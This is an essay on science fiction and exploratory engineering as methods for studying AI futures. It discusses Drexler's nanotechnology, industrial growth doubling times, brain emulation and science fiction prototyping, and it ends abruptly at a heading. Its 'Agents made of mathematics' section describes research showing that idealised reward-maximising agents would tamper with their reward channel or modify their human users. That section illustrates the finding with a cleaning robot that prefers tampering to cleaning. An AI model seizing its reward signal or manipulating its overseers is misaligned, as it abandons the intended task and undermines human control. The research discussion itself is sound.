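# Science Fiction and Exploratory Engineering as Ways of Studying AI Futures

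## What the two methods are and what they are asked to do

Science fiction and exploratory engineering are ways of studying technologies and societies that do not yet exist. A science fiction writer invents a world that differs from ours and tells what happens to people in it. An exploratory engineer uses established science to calculate whether a machine that nobody can yet build could work, and how well. Both methods are older than research on artificial intelligence (AI), but they now have a place in it because people who study the dangers of advanced AI have to reason about systems that no laboratory has made. These people disagree about how much either method can teach them.

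### From story to calculation

Speculative fiction is invented narrative set in a world that differs from ours, and science fiction is its main branch. Most people who write it want to tell a good story, but some researchers use it as a research tool. In *Building Possible Worlds*, Fischer and Mehnert (2021) borrow worldbuilding from novelists, who work out an invented place's objects, inhabitants, laws and values so that they fit together, and turn it into a workshop exercise on new technologies. They object that ordinary talk of the future describes a device but leaves out the society around it, including the routines it upsets and the people who decline to use it or use it for something else. They want a "thick description", a term they take from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. In their view, which is stricter than most, speculation yields knowledge only of the assumptions that the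 speculators already hold, not of what will happen.

Exploratory engineering means designing and analysing systems that nobody can yet build, using only well-established science, to show what is possible. The name comes from K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, the making of things with atomic precision. Vladimir_Nesov (2010) explains in *Exploratory Engineering*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, that an exploratory design leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to a product as an ordinary design does.

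Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the procedure in a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures*. The engineer starts from the materials and physics that the universe allows, ignores the budget, and works out the details as finely as the question needs. Where a figure is uncertain, the engineer adds a safety factor, a deliberate margin so that the conclusion still holds if the inputs are somewhat wrong. The resulting design may look ridiculous to later engineers. Sandberg's example is the British Interplanetary Society, whose members worked out in the late 1930s how to send a person to the Moon and back with the rocketry of the day. Their ship burned solid fuel and had little in common with Apollo, and after the war they revised the design using what they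 had learned about liquid fuel from the German V-2.

They didn't need to guess which rocket would eventually be built. A single design that ought to work was enough to establish what engineers of this kind call a capability lower bound, a demonstration that future technology could do at least as much as that design. Such a bound doesn't predict when the technology will arrive or what design it will use. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes a post in which Drexler described his own aim in these terms.

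Two other forms are the narrative scenario and the forecast. A narrative scenario is a dated, story-like account of how events might unfold, offered as a serious possibility and often backed by calculations. AI 2027, published in 2025, is the best-known one about AI. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or when, with a probability attached, such as "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow." It doesn't need a plot or a blueprint.

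Actual works seldom fit one of these names exactly. Van Notten (2003), who drew up a typology of scenarios with colleagues for the journal *Futures*, treated the types as extremes and noted that hybrids are common in practice. Foresight Institute's *Bottom-Up Technology*, a chapter of a popular book on nanotechnology, takes the reader on an imagined tour of molecular manufacturing while promising that "the science isn't fiction". Clark (2026) put a graph of AI systems' scores on more than 40 benchmarks and a short story about the singularity (runaway AI progress) in the same issue of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 458*. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, used fiction as survey data. They asked news consumers, technology developers and content creators in the European Union for stories of about 300 words on the harm that generative AI might do to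 the news in five years' time. They required a setting, characters and a plot, and also asked for plausibility. Works are therefore better placed along a line, with a novel that contains no numbers near one end, a page of equations near the other, and many works in between.

### Possible, plausible, probable

Professional futurists classify futures using standard terms, including possible, plausible and probable. In *The Futures Cone, use and history*, Voros (2017) calls a future possible if it might happen given knowledge that nobody has yet but somebody might someday acquire, and gives warp drive as an example. A plausible future could happen on our current understanding of how the world works, including both physical laws and social processes. A probable future is likely to happen, usually based on current trends. Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also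 possible. These classifications are judgements made at a particular time, and they can change. Voros points out that the Moon landing was first considered "preposterous" and passed through most of the other classes before it happened.

When exploratory engineers call a machine possible, they mean that known physics permits it. This is a stronger claim than Voros's "possible" and closer to his "plausible", but it covers only the physical half of plausibility. For example, a design for a Moon rocket does not show whether any government would pay for one.

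A second common way to divide scenarios is by what the user wants to know. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) separate predictive scenarios (what will happen?) from explorative ones (what can happen?) and normative ones (how can we reach a given target?). Predictive scenarios include forecasts and "what if" studies, as summarized in FoAM's *Scenario methods*. Börjeson and colleagues concede that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two early scenario writers, would not have called a forecast a scenario, but include forecasts because practitioners use the word that way. They add that one study can contain several types.

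Most speculative fiction and nearly all exploratory engineering are explorative in this sense. A writer who describes a desirable society and then works back to the steps that lead there is using the normative kind. Kieslich and colleagues think the explorative kind is best for assessing AI's effects, since in their view nobody can predict those effects and plausibility is the sensible standard. A narrative scenario is harder to classify, because its writer may intend it as one possible future, but readers easily take its dated events as a prediction.

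### Three questions about one factory

Someone worried about a future technology may be asking whether it can exist, whether and when it will arrive, or what it would be like to live through. Much confusion in this field comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac", published in November 1955, is about AI-run factories that build more factories. Engineers built them underground during a war to keep the population supplied. After the war, the survivors cannot run their own economy because the factories keep collecting raw materials and delivering goods, and repair or rebuild themselves when damaged. At the end, a nearly destroyed factory shoots out metal seeds that grow into miniature factories. History of Information's *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication* (2013) places the story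 among the earliest science fiction about self-replicating machines. Readers learn something about living beside a supplier that nobody can switch off, and how a glut of free goods might feel like an occupation. Dick had no reason to work out whether such a factory could find enough ore or energy to copy itself, and the story does not address it.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, did work out something like it. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. Using US government tables of what each industry buys from the others, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. This bears on whether a self-expanding industry can exist and how fast it could grow. Binder also argues that citizens of such a country might lose influence over rulers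 who no longer need taxpayers or soldiers, but he bases this on an analogy with oil states, not on the tables.

Neither man gives a date. Binder's "doubles every year" applies only once AGI exists, and he writes that no one knows whether that will be in 2030 or 2050. To turn his result into a forecast, one would have to estimate the probabilities that AGI arrives by some date, that the owners of the machines reinvest most of what they make, and that governments let them. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum likewise wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

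Drexler's work had faced this objection years before. He describes his method as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law", and "timeless" is accurate. The economist Robin Hanson quotes this phrase in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that physics allows the advanced nanotechnology Drexler describes, but denies that this tells us how fast we will get there. He says the same physics fits a world in which technology keeps growing at its present rate for a few more centuries, and his own guess for full nanotechnology was one to three centuries. *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions*, an Oxford Martin School article on Drexler's work, likewise calls the time needed to reach these technologies "unknown".

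In the Hear This Idea interview, Sandberg acknowledges that his book on the far future has ended up with "nobody around", because he studies the outer limits of what intelligent life could do and leaves out individual lives. He agrees that an account of a post-human Mrs. Brown's ordinary day in the year one million would be more interesting to read, but says it would be "a very different book".

### Median, most likely year and error bars

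Forecasters who do try to say when have a small vocabulary that newspapers often garble. Suppose a forecaster is asked about the arrival of some machine and gives these chances (the figures are invented):

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 5% | 5% |
| 2030 | 8% | 13% |
| 2031 | 14% | 27% |
| 2032 | 10% | 37% |
| 2033 | 8% | 45% |
| 2034 | 6% | 51% |
| 2035 to 2060, thinly spread | 44% | 95% |
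| After 2060, or never | 5% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2031, but the forecaster gives it only a 14% chance. The median is 2034, meaning the forecaster thinks the machine is about as likely as not to arrive by the end of that year. The median is later than the most likely year because a project can slip by decades but cannot finish before today. A narrative scenario has to be set in some year, and a writer who honestly picks the most likely one will describe the machine arriving earlier than their own median.

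Error bars give the range in which a quantity is said to lie with a given probability. Here the 90% error bars run from 2030 to 2060, which leaves a 5% chance that the date is earlier and a 5% chance that it is later. Costs and growth rates can have error bars too. Error bars allow for error in both directions, whereas a safety factor guards against error in only one, so a bridge can be stronger than its load requires but not weaker. Error bars also express a belief, and whether it deserves trust depends on the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a hundred 90% ranges, about ninety should contain the true value.

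### Why the study of AI risk needs some such method

Insurers can price fire cover without imagining anything, because houses burn every year and the fires are recorded. The events that most worry researchers on AI risk have no such record. Many of them involve superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, which has never existed. Parts of the problem do produce data, such as benchmark scores or the industrial purchases in Binder's tables, but researchers still have to reason from that data to a situation it doesn't cover.

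Waiting for better data also carries a risk. Fischer and Mehnert cite a dilemma that David Collingridge, a writer on the control of technology, described around 1980. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody can foresee the need to change it. By the time the need is clear, change is slow and expensive. Lawmakers have also begun to demand foresight. Kieslich and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act, then in draft, refers repeatedly to "reasonably foreseeable risks", which implies that companies and regulators have some way of foreseeing them.

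*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how hard it would be to build the particular things they fear or hope for from it, such as nanotechnology or new bioweapons. It recommends exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI added, but grants that this shows a plausible pathway to a technology "rather than saying when exactly it'll exist".

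The debate over stories and calculations comes down to four tests. The first is detail. A richly specified future may bring out consequences that a summary hides, but every added event makes the whole less probable, and people who judge a detailed combination more likely than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy. The second is whether error bars around an unprecedented event measure anything or only make a guess look respectable. The third is track record, since novelists, engineers and forecasters have been describing the future for well over a century and some of the dates they named have passed. The fourth is reception, meaning what researchers, policymakers and the public do with each kind of work.

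## The case for exploratory engineering

Exploratory engineers can be confident because they claim little. One workable design is enough to set a lower bound on what is possible, so they can pick whichever design is easiest to defend. Anyone who wanted to show that a technology could never exist would have to rule out every possible design, and forecasters are trying to name the path that people will in fact take. Drexler and Sandberg both rely on this advantage, and the steps of their method make most sense as ways of protecting it.

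### What each step is for

Exploratory engineers start with science that is unlikely to change. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay named after Drexler's other term for the method, contrasts mature physics and chemistry with theories of climate and society, which it describes as much more likely to change. Engineers don't need to be able to make the parts, as long as they can calculate how the finished parts would behave. Drexler gives an example, quoted by Futurismic, from the early 20th century. Nobody then had the metalworking skills to build a large aerospace vehicle, but engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of a large, well-made aluminium structure. That was enough to make them confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

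How detailed the sketch needs to be depends on the question. Sandberg told the careers charity 80,000 Hours about a calculation he once did on humanity living as software. He found that solar panels on part of the Sahara, powering a proposed type of computer, could keep everyone running indefinitely. Such a calculation needs figures for the sunlight, the area and the energy computing uses, but not a wiring diagram. Sandberg thinks this future slightly unlikely, because somebody would eventually want to explore space, but that doesn't affect the calculation, which only addresses whether it is feasible.

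Where several parts would do the job, the engineer picks the one whose behavior is easiest to calculate, even if a builder would never use it. The engineer also applies a safety factor to uncertain figures. If a cable has to hold 10 tonnes and its calculated strength is 40 tonnes, it will hold even if that figure is three times too high. The engineer ignores the budget, because what people will pay for doesn't determine what could exist. The engineer claims only a lower bound on what is possible.

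The conclusion can even be safer when several designs might work and we don't know which is best. If three independent designs each have a 70% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Drexler's *Nanosystems* refers to this as "confidence from 'uncertainty'" in a heading in its appendix on method. The calculation is wrong if the designs are not independent. For example, if all three depend on the same mistaken figure for the strength of a chemical bond, all three will fail.

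### Nanosystems and its diamond gears

Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) is the standard book-length example of the method. It analyzes machinery with parts a few atoms across, which would build products by placing molecules one at a time. Drexler first spends seven chapters on physical principles, including how far heat makes tiny parts wobble, how often radiation breaks them and how much energy they waste. He then turns to bearings, gears, pumps and motors, followed by mechanical computers and a complete manufacturing system.

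The book opens by listing capabilities that Drexler considers physically possible and achievable in practice (reproduced in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki, 2024). Each device would perform more than a million assembly operations a second. A system of such devices would assemble a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (about 2 hours and 47 minutes), and a production system could double its capital stock in the same time.

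A rough calculation shows that these figures are consistent. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each arm placed a million atoms a second, one at a time, a factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ arms to place them all in 10,000 seconds. Rintamaki gives the size of Drexler's arm as 4 million atoms, so the arms would weigh about 0.4 grams in total. If they were a thousand times slower than Drexler assumed, the factory would need 400 grams of them and could still fit on a desk. The calculation leaves out the casing, pumps and cooling, which also matter. But it illustrates a large safety factor, and shows why an engineer might trust the general conclusion without trusting the exact speed of an arm. Rintamaki similarly concludes that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if the machines would not be as fast or as strong as the book suggests.

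Drexler designed most of his machinery to be made of diamond and similar stiff materials. According to Sandberg in the Hear This Idea interview, Drexler chose diamond because its behavior is easy to calculate. He could simulate diamond gears and prove things about them, whereas proteins, which might be a more feasible route to powerful nanotechnology, were much harder to simulate in the early 1990s.

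Drexler's other writing supports this. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, had already proposed starting with protein design to build devices to atomic specifications. The last part of *Nanosystems* works backwards from diamond-like machinery, through softer systems that operate in liquid, to molecules that chemists and biotechnologists might make first. In a later newsletter, *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, he still begins with protein engineering and says that the chain of developments after it "remains long". Showing that nobody will ever build a diamond gear therefore doesn't refute the argument, as long as some other material does at least as well. It would be more damaging to show that the gear could not work or that no sequence of steps leads to it, which is what the chemists who dispute Drexler's work have tried to show.

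### Why design something nobody can build?

Freitas and Merkle (2004) argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that nobody can say how hard a machine is to build without at least one worked example. They are replying to researchers who think a design is pointless until laboratories can make the parts. Once a design exists, an experimenter can object that components A and B look feasible but C is hopeless, and the designer can replace C. After enough rounds, the designers know a range of possible machines and the trade-offs between them.

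Freitas and Merkle's best example is Charles Babbage, the English inventor who by 1834 had planned an entirely mechanical general-purpose computer. It was to hold a thousand 50-digit numbers, but nobody built it. Yet Joseph Henry had made an electrical relay in 1831, and by the 1850s relays were common in the telegraph business. In 1941, Konrad Zuse built a programmable computer with about 2,600 relays. Freitas and Merkle conclude that a relay computer was possible in the 1850s, and that Babbage could have brought about the computer almost a century earlier if he had explored more designs and found more allies.

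This is hindsight, and they chose the case to suit their argument. One of their footnotes also complicates it. In 1878, a committee of British scientists examined Babbage's plans and understood what the machine would be good for, but advised against building it because the plans were incomplete and nobody knew the cost. Funders may therefore need more than the lower bound that satisfies a philosopher.

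### Growing an industry 10,000-fold

One of the most useful numbers exploratory engineering can provide for studying AI risk is a doubling time, the time an industry takes to double in size. Suppose that AI systems run a small industry of mines, power plants and robot factories that can make every part of itself. The industry can grow without any single machine copying itself. Freitas and Merkle explain that in Drexler's molecular factory, specialist devices that cannot reproduce alone make all the parts for one another, so the factory as a whole can expand.

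How long would such an industry take to grow 10,000-fold? The number of doublings is the power to which 2 must rise to give 10,000, which is log 10,000 ÷ log 2, or about 13.3. The rest is multiplication:

| Time for one doubling | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.3 years |
| 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 month | 1.1 years |
| 1 week | 3 months |
| 10,000 seconds (the *Nanosystems* figure) | 37 hours |

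The size of the first factory matters much less than the doubling time. If the factory is ten times smaller than expected, the industry needs only 3.3 more doublings to catch up, whereas a doubling time ten times longer than expected makes the whole process take ten times as long. Anyone disputing the result should therefore focus on the doubling time.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) tries to estimate how fast AI could expand industrial production. Davidson and Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and call it a rough research note. They expect AI systems to begin by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Fully autonomous robot factories would come next, followed by nanotechnology. According to the paper's summary, the factories could replicate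 about once a year using today's physical technology if AI did all the thinking. Binder's calculation from American industrial tables also gave roughly one doubling a year, and Moorhouse reports that Binder gets this result even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates share their largest assumption, that labour costs almost nothing. They are lower bounds on what technology could achieve, since nobody has to invent a better mine or robot, but not on what will happen, because people could put the output into something other than more factories.

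Growth might also speed up as the machines improve. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* quotes Davidson and Hadshar as thinking it likely that the number of robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the number starts by doubling once a year and the pace doubles after every fifth doubling, the 10,000-fold expansion takes about 8.3 years instead of 13.3. If the pace doubles after every doubling, the expansion takes about two years, but the thirteenth doubling takes only about two hours. That is roughly the speed Drexler calculated for molecular factories, so without something like nanotechnology the acceleration would have to level off well before then.

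Other estimates give faster doublings. Epoch AI describes a minimal solar power system that Binder designed for an economy with abundant robot labour, and reports that it could double within weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, covers the case for weekly doublings and the limits natural resources might impose. The commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* objects that the energy involved may prevent a solar-powered factory from doubling as quickly as Davidson and Hadshar suppose. This objection is useful because someone can settle it, at least in part, by comparing the energy that goes into a panel and a factory with the energy the panel produces.

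Physics also limits how many doublings are possible. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power. An economy 10,000 times larger, with the same energy use per unit of output, would need 200,000 terawatts, more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The full 10,000-fold expansion is therefore more plausible for an industry that starts small or one that leaves the planet.

Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg considered the second possibility in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). As Epoch AI summarises their argument, they took a 1980s design for a self-copying space probe, added a procedure for taking planets apart, and worked through the physics. They concluded that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. Sandberg likewise told Hear This Idea that building a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, would probably take decades once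 someone began. He found it harder to say when anyone would decide to begin, and joked that the environmental impact statement might take 400 years.

### Agents made of mathematics

Growth calculations address what machines could do, but people who worry about AI also want to know what an AI system would try to do, and physics can tell them little about that. In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard extended the method to this question. They wanted to learn about whole classes of future systems from the systems' mathematical structure, whereas software testing and formal verification require a particular system. They admitted that this went "a bit beyond" what Drexler had meant.

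Their starting point was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent that collects reward in an unknown world. AIXI considers every universe that a computer program could generate. It gives each one a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the program in bits, so a universe with a program 10 bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. It updates these weights with each observation using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. In the simplest version, this is the action that maximizes the sum of 2^(−ℓ) × (future reward) over all the programs that fit its observations.

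No computer could run the original AIXI, because it would have to check infinitely many programs. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore exclude it from exploratory engineering and use finite variants that a computer could run in principle. A crude approximation can play Pac-Man. AIXI appeals to them because it was the first model of general intelligent behaviour with a complete formal specification, so researchers can prove things about it.

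In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed several kinds of advanced agent modelled on AIXI and showed, according to Muehlhauser and Hibbard's summary of their paper, that these agents would seize direct control of their own inputs. This is usually called wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains and neglected to eat.

A hypothetical example shows why a reward maximiser would tamper with its reward channel. A cleaning robot earns 0.8 points a minute for cleaning. It could instead spend three minutes tampering with the channel, earning nothing, and then receive 1 point a minute permanently. Both plans give 12 points over 15 minutes, and tampering gives more over any longer period. The robot needs no malice or malfunction to prefer tampering, and a cleverer robot would discover the option sooner.

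Researchers also used the models to look for remedies. Ring and Orseau found that some types of agent avoid the problem. Hibbard showed in 2012 that an agent can avoid it if it knows something about its environment beforehand, it has a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) instead of a reward signal, and that function refers to its internal model of the world. Daniel Dewey found that AIXI-like agents will in general modify whatever part of the environment produces their rewards, including human users, whom an agent might replace with something more reliable. He proposed agents that learn people's preferences from evidence. Designers then face the hard problem of specifying what counts as evidence.

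Exploratory engineering supports weaker conclusions about real AI systems than about Drexler's gears. A theorem about AIXI-like agents is certain for every system that fits the definition, but nobody has a settled theory of intelligence for determining which real systems do. *Nanosystems* relies on physical laws that have been tested in countless experiments and hold for any gear of any material, whereas AIXI is only a definition. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that some experts doubt that approximating AIXI will lead to human-level AI. An engineer who is unsure of a part's strength can double its thickness, but no equivalent safety factor protects against having analysed the wrong kind of mind.

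The work still has some value as a warning. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare it with Butler Lampson's 1973 paper on the "confinement problem" in computer security, which used theoretical models to identify a problem that other researchers then worked on. A single well-understood agent that wireheads is enough to show that an agent can maximise reward without doing the intended job. People have to examine a given AI system to find out whether it behaves this way.

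Epoch AI proposes a safer way to bring AI into the method, similar to Drexler's choice of diamond. Nobody knows how to model a superintelligence, but everyone has some idea of what human experts can do. Epoch AI therefore asks whether a billion AI systems, each at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every mental task, could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years. If they could, a billion much smarter systems surely could too. If they couldn't, the smarter systems still might, and the engineer would gain only a clearer idea of what the two sides disagree about.

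### Whole brain emulation and its missing step

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in fine detail and running a working copy of it on a computer. In 2008, Sandberg held a workshop on it in Oxford with neuroscientists, computer scientists and nanotechnologists, which produced a kind of roadmap. One neuroscientist said the project was impossible because, by his or her calculation, a scan at the agreed resolution would produce more data than anyone could store. All three computer scientists at the table stood up and shouted about data compression. Having to put numbers on the objection had turned a claim of impossibility into a data storage problem, which is a good example of why such numbers are useful.

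When Sandberg told this story in 2023, he broke the remaining work into parts. Scientists could already fix, slice and scan small volumes of brain, and had mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's brain. Scanning a human brain would be a matter of scaling up, to a warehouse full of electron microscopes with robots to carry the slices. Computers were powerful enough to simulate a fly's brain, but larger simulations would need very fast connections between processors.

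Nobody had a way to turn the images into a running model. An image shows where the neurons are and which ones touch, but a simulation also needs the parameters that govern how each neuron responds. Sandberg said that we probably do not yet know whether function can be inferred from images at all, and he wanted another workshop on that question.

So he doesn't claim a lower bound here, and he says that exploratory engineering has not proved brain emulation possible. A safety factor wouldn't help, because it allows for error in a figure, and the problem here is a step that might not exist. The roadmap has the more modest use of showing engineers what to work on. One can improve microscopes, another processors, and a third can study the question that could make the whole project fail. Philosophers who deny that software can be conscious would still object even if every step worked.

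### Hanson's objection, and Mrs. Brown

Robin Hanson, a friendly critic, writes on Overcoming Bias that Drexler is one of his heroes. He doubts that much in *Nanosystems* is very wrong and credits the book with helping inspire his own work on a society of emulated brains. He also accepts many of Drexler's conclusions about mature nanotechnology, such as factories not much bigger than their products and running costs close to the price of energy, cooling and raw materials, but he objects to what Drexler does next.

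Drexler writes as though full nanotechnology might arrive suddenly, and worries about abrupt shifts in military power. Hanson finds no argument for this, beyond the fact that advanced nanotechnology would do things quickly once it existed. Jet aircraft can circle the world in a short time, he points out, but that hardly meant that the first industrial nation could conquer it. Writing 27 years after Drexler's first book, he guessed that the field had come 10 to 30% of the way, with no sign of acceleration. (At a steady pace that leaves roughly 60 to 240 years, a little less than the one to three centuries he states.)

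Hanson is right, and the doubling times are open to the same objection. An exploratory engineer can narrow the gap between knowing what is possible and knowing when it will come, but can't close it. Epoch AI suggests defining a technology exactly, assuming a certain number of AI workers with certain abilities and equipment, and then estimating how long they would need. This gives a duration conditional on those assumptions, which is more than Drexler's physics provides, but it doesn't give a date. The duration also depends on two quantities that Sandberg considers entirely independent: how much intelligence we can cheaply get, and how hard the remaining technology is. If each advance is much harder than the last, even an enormous supply of AI labour might produce only slow progress.

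Hanson is harsher about Drexler's social predictions. Drexler expects nanotechnology to make people so rich that they will feel they have enough and lose much of their reason to fight. Hanson calls this wishful thinking. He says most economists gave up long ago on the idea that people stop wanting more, and that those with less energy or poorer designs would still feel poor beside their neighbours. Engineering calculations could not settle this argument. Policymakers face a similar difficulty, because the right rules often depend on which design people adopt. A proof that fission can drive a turbine, for example, would have revealed little about how nuclear power would be regulated. Sandberg says that reactors worked better when large and could also help make weapons, and that both facts shaped the regulations.

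Sandberg acknowledges the limits of his expertise. He can say how much gold the universe contains, and how much of it you could pile up before it collapsed into a black hole, but not whether a tenth golden pyramid would be worth having. His grand futures have nobody in them, as he admits, for the same reason. He told 80,000 Hours that we don't know what goals future people will have, so he looks for the limits within which they will choose. To describe an ordinary day for Mrs. Brown, the post-human he leaves out, he would have to decide what she wants. He hopes to write a popular version of the book that makes readers feel "in your body" that they want to get to such a future. He wants to keep the big version for the equations, so that he can say with confidence that he knows how to move a galaxy.

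## The case for speculative fiction

Novelists have to start with a character like Mrs. Brown, and people who defend speculative fiction as a way of studying the future consider this its main advantage. A writer whose heroine helps to move a galaxy must decide why she took the job, who gives her orders and who at home thinks the project is a mistake, all of which Sandberg can leave out of his equations. Defenders argue that a technology changes the world through the people and institutions that take it up, and that writing a story is a good way to work out how those people would behave. An old saying, usually credited to the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl, is that a good story predicts the traffic jam as well as the car, though most of these defenders don't claim to predict anything.

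In Andrew Dana Hudson's story "Under the Grid" (2018), Detroit has put up scaffolding for a solar roof over the city. Each property owner has to generate power in the column of air above the property, and homeowners' associations coordinate what people do there. Krystal, who is chronically ill, uses her column to shelter migratory birds displaced by climate change, and her association threatens to evict her. Her daughter Ingrid, who helps run the grid, joins her campaign to change the rules, but they lose the vote. An engineer could calculate how much power the roof would produce, but couldn't predict the threatened eviction from that, because it follows from a rule that somebody chose for managing the roof.

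### Seven uses in technology assessment

Hudson wrote the story for a project of Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination. The center puts fiction writers and artists into small teams with engineers, policy experts and other specialists, and publishes the resulting stories alongside essays. Its staff see this as a form of technology assessment, the study of a technology's effects on society. In *Seven science fictional affordances for technology assessment*, Eschrich, Finn and Wylie (2026) describe seven things that fiction contributed to books they produced with money from NASA and other US federal bodies. They use Hudson's story to show how fiction can bring out unforeseen consequences, especially ones that fall harder on some people than on others.

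Speculative fiction can also present many voices, a quality called "polyvocality". For *Cities of Light* (2021), four teams each imagined a solar-powered American city. In the Chicago team's version, residents slow down during the dark winters and go back to old ways of storing food. In Portland, people fight over whether to legalise off-grid generators. Fiction can also treat the future as something people design. In Corey Pressman's "Divided Light", one young lover lives in a heavily surveilled Phoenix under a giant solar roof and the other belongs to an anarchic band of desert nomads. Both communities run on sunlight, so readers can see that solar power need not lead to one way of life.

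Stories also bring in motives that policy papers tend to leave out. Carter Meland's "Generating Hope" is set in an alternative Cold War America where families keep small sealed caskets of nuclear waste in or near their homes out of patriotism. Real debates about where to store the waste mostly concern jobs, compensation and the risk of leaks, and a planner who considered only those would miss how far pride or a sense of duty could override them. Stories can also take an unexpected point of view. Raj, the narrator of Deji Bryce Olukotun's "The Scent of the Freetails", is a petrochemical engineer from Guyana who has worked for decades to fit in in Texas, and a move to a solar-powered community threatens the identity he has built. The community also limits outdoor lighting so that people can see the stars, which worries Raj because his daughter has a prosthetic leg.

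Some stories are meant to start arguments. In Carter Scholz's "Vanguard 2.0", a technician who clears debris from orbit suspects that his billionaire employer wants to put weapons there. Scholz never reveals whether he is right, so readers have to decide what the technician should do without knowing the employer's plans. The last of the seven uses is to show how technical and social problems are entangled. In Madeline Ashby's "Death on Mars", an astronaut on one of Mars's moons is hiding a terminal cancer diagnosis. She volunteers for a fatal repair to a broken drill, but her corpse could contaminate the samples that the crew came to collect. The story connects medical privacy, drill maintenance and contamination, which a mission planner might have handled separately.

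Eschrich and colleagues are describing their own work, and they say they have not tried to measure its effectiveness. Their contributors are also disproportionately well-off and from universities. They concede that other methods can include several voices or treat the future as a matter of choice. Their stronger claim is that fiction is especially suited to emotion, marginal perspectives and entangled problems, and the examples support it. A risk register could include Raj's worry about street lighting, but only after someone had thought of it.

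### From a premise to things to watch for

Brian David Johnson turned this kind of writing into a procedure that engineers can follow. He worked at Intel, which has to design chips years before anyone uses them, and later became its chief futurist. He calls the procedure science fiction prototyping. In the interview published as Fast Company Middle East's *Sci-fi prototyping*, he explains that it looks up to ten years ahead and has five steps:

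1. Build a world, with people and places, from research on the technology.
2. Introduce an inflection point, such as a new device or a threat.
3. Work out how it affects the people and their surroundings.
4. Introduce a second inflection point, which is either a solution or the discovery that there isn't one.
5. Ask what the story has taught you.

The first step takes the most research. *Science Fiction Prototyping*, a set of notes on Johnson's book, lists questions to ask, including what the best and worst outcomes could be and how the technology would work in an average home. Johnson also tells writers to include clutter. According to *science fiction prototyping preliminary* (2012), a blog post by an attendee of one of his workshops, he said that real "houses are hairy" and that minimalist visions of the future look like prisons.

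In Farsight's *How futurists use science fiction to model future threats*, Johnson describes *Two days after Tuesday*, a graphic novella his team made for the network company Cisco. Hackers start with a small phishing attack on somebody at the edge of a supply chain and use it to open a gap in a port's security. Terrorists then smuggle in a radioactive bomb and set it off in Manhattan at rush hour. Cisco's engineers can search this sequence of events for the cheapest place to intervene. They might find it at the small supplier, which a list of dangers to Manhattan would probably not include.

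The story can also produce a list of things to monitor. Johnson told Fast Company Middle East that his students enter the possible outcomes in a spreadsheet or database and pick out observable signs that one of them is beginning to happen. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he worked with epidemiologists on the West Coast of the United States who were tracking infections, hospitalisations and deaths. He says the stories added signs of cultural and economic unrest to that list.

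Johnson said "It all happened" when asked how that work compared with events. This is weak evidence for the method, because his scenarios ranged from a very stable society to one without water or power, and so wide a range was almost certain to include what happened. In the same interview he also says he isn't trying to predict the future, which is easier to defend. The extra signs could have been worth tracking even if none of the stories came true.

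The procedure also has few safeguards against the author's bias. The workshop participant found the five-step plan "incredibly skeletal" beside an eight-step method of scenario development that makes planners examine their own biases and nearly every outside force. Johnson proposes embracing the author's bias, having several people write about the same premise, and comparing the results. Another remedy is to give the last step to people who didn't invent the story, since they should find it easier to say which parts are silly. For *Generative AI and News Consumption* (2025), researchers held workshops to create fictions about AI and the news, pushed "to the point of discomfort", and then asked experts to assess the impacts and assumptions in them.

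### Fiction for military planning

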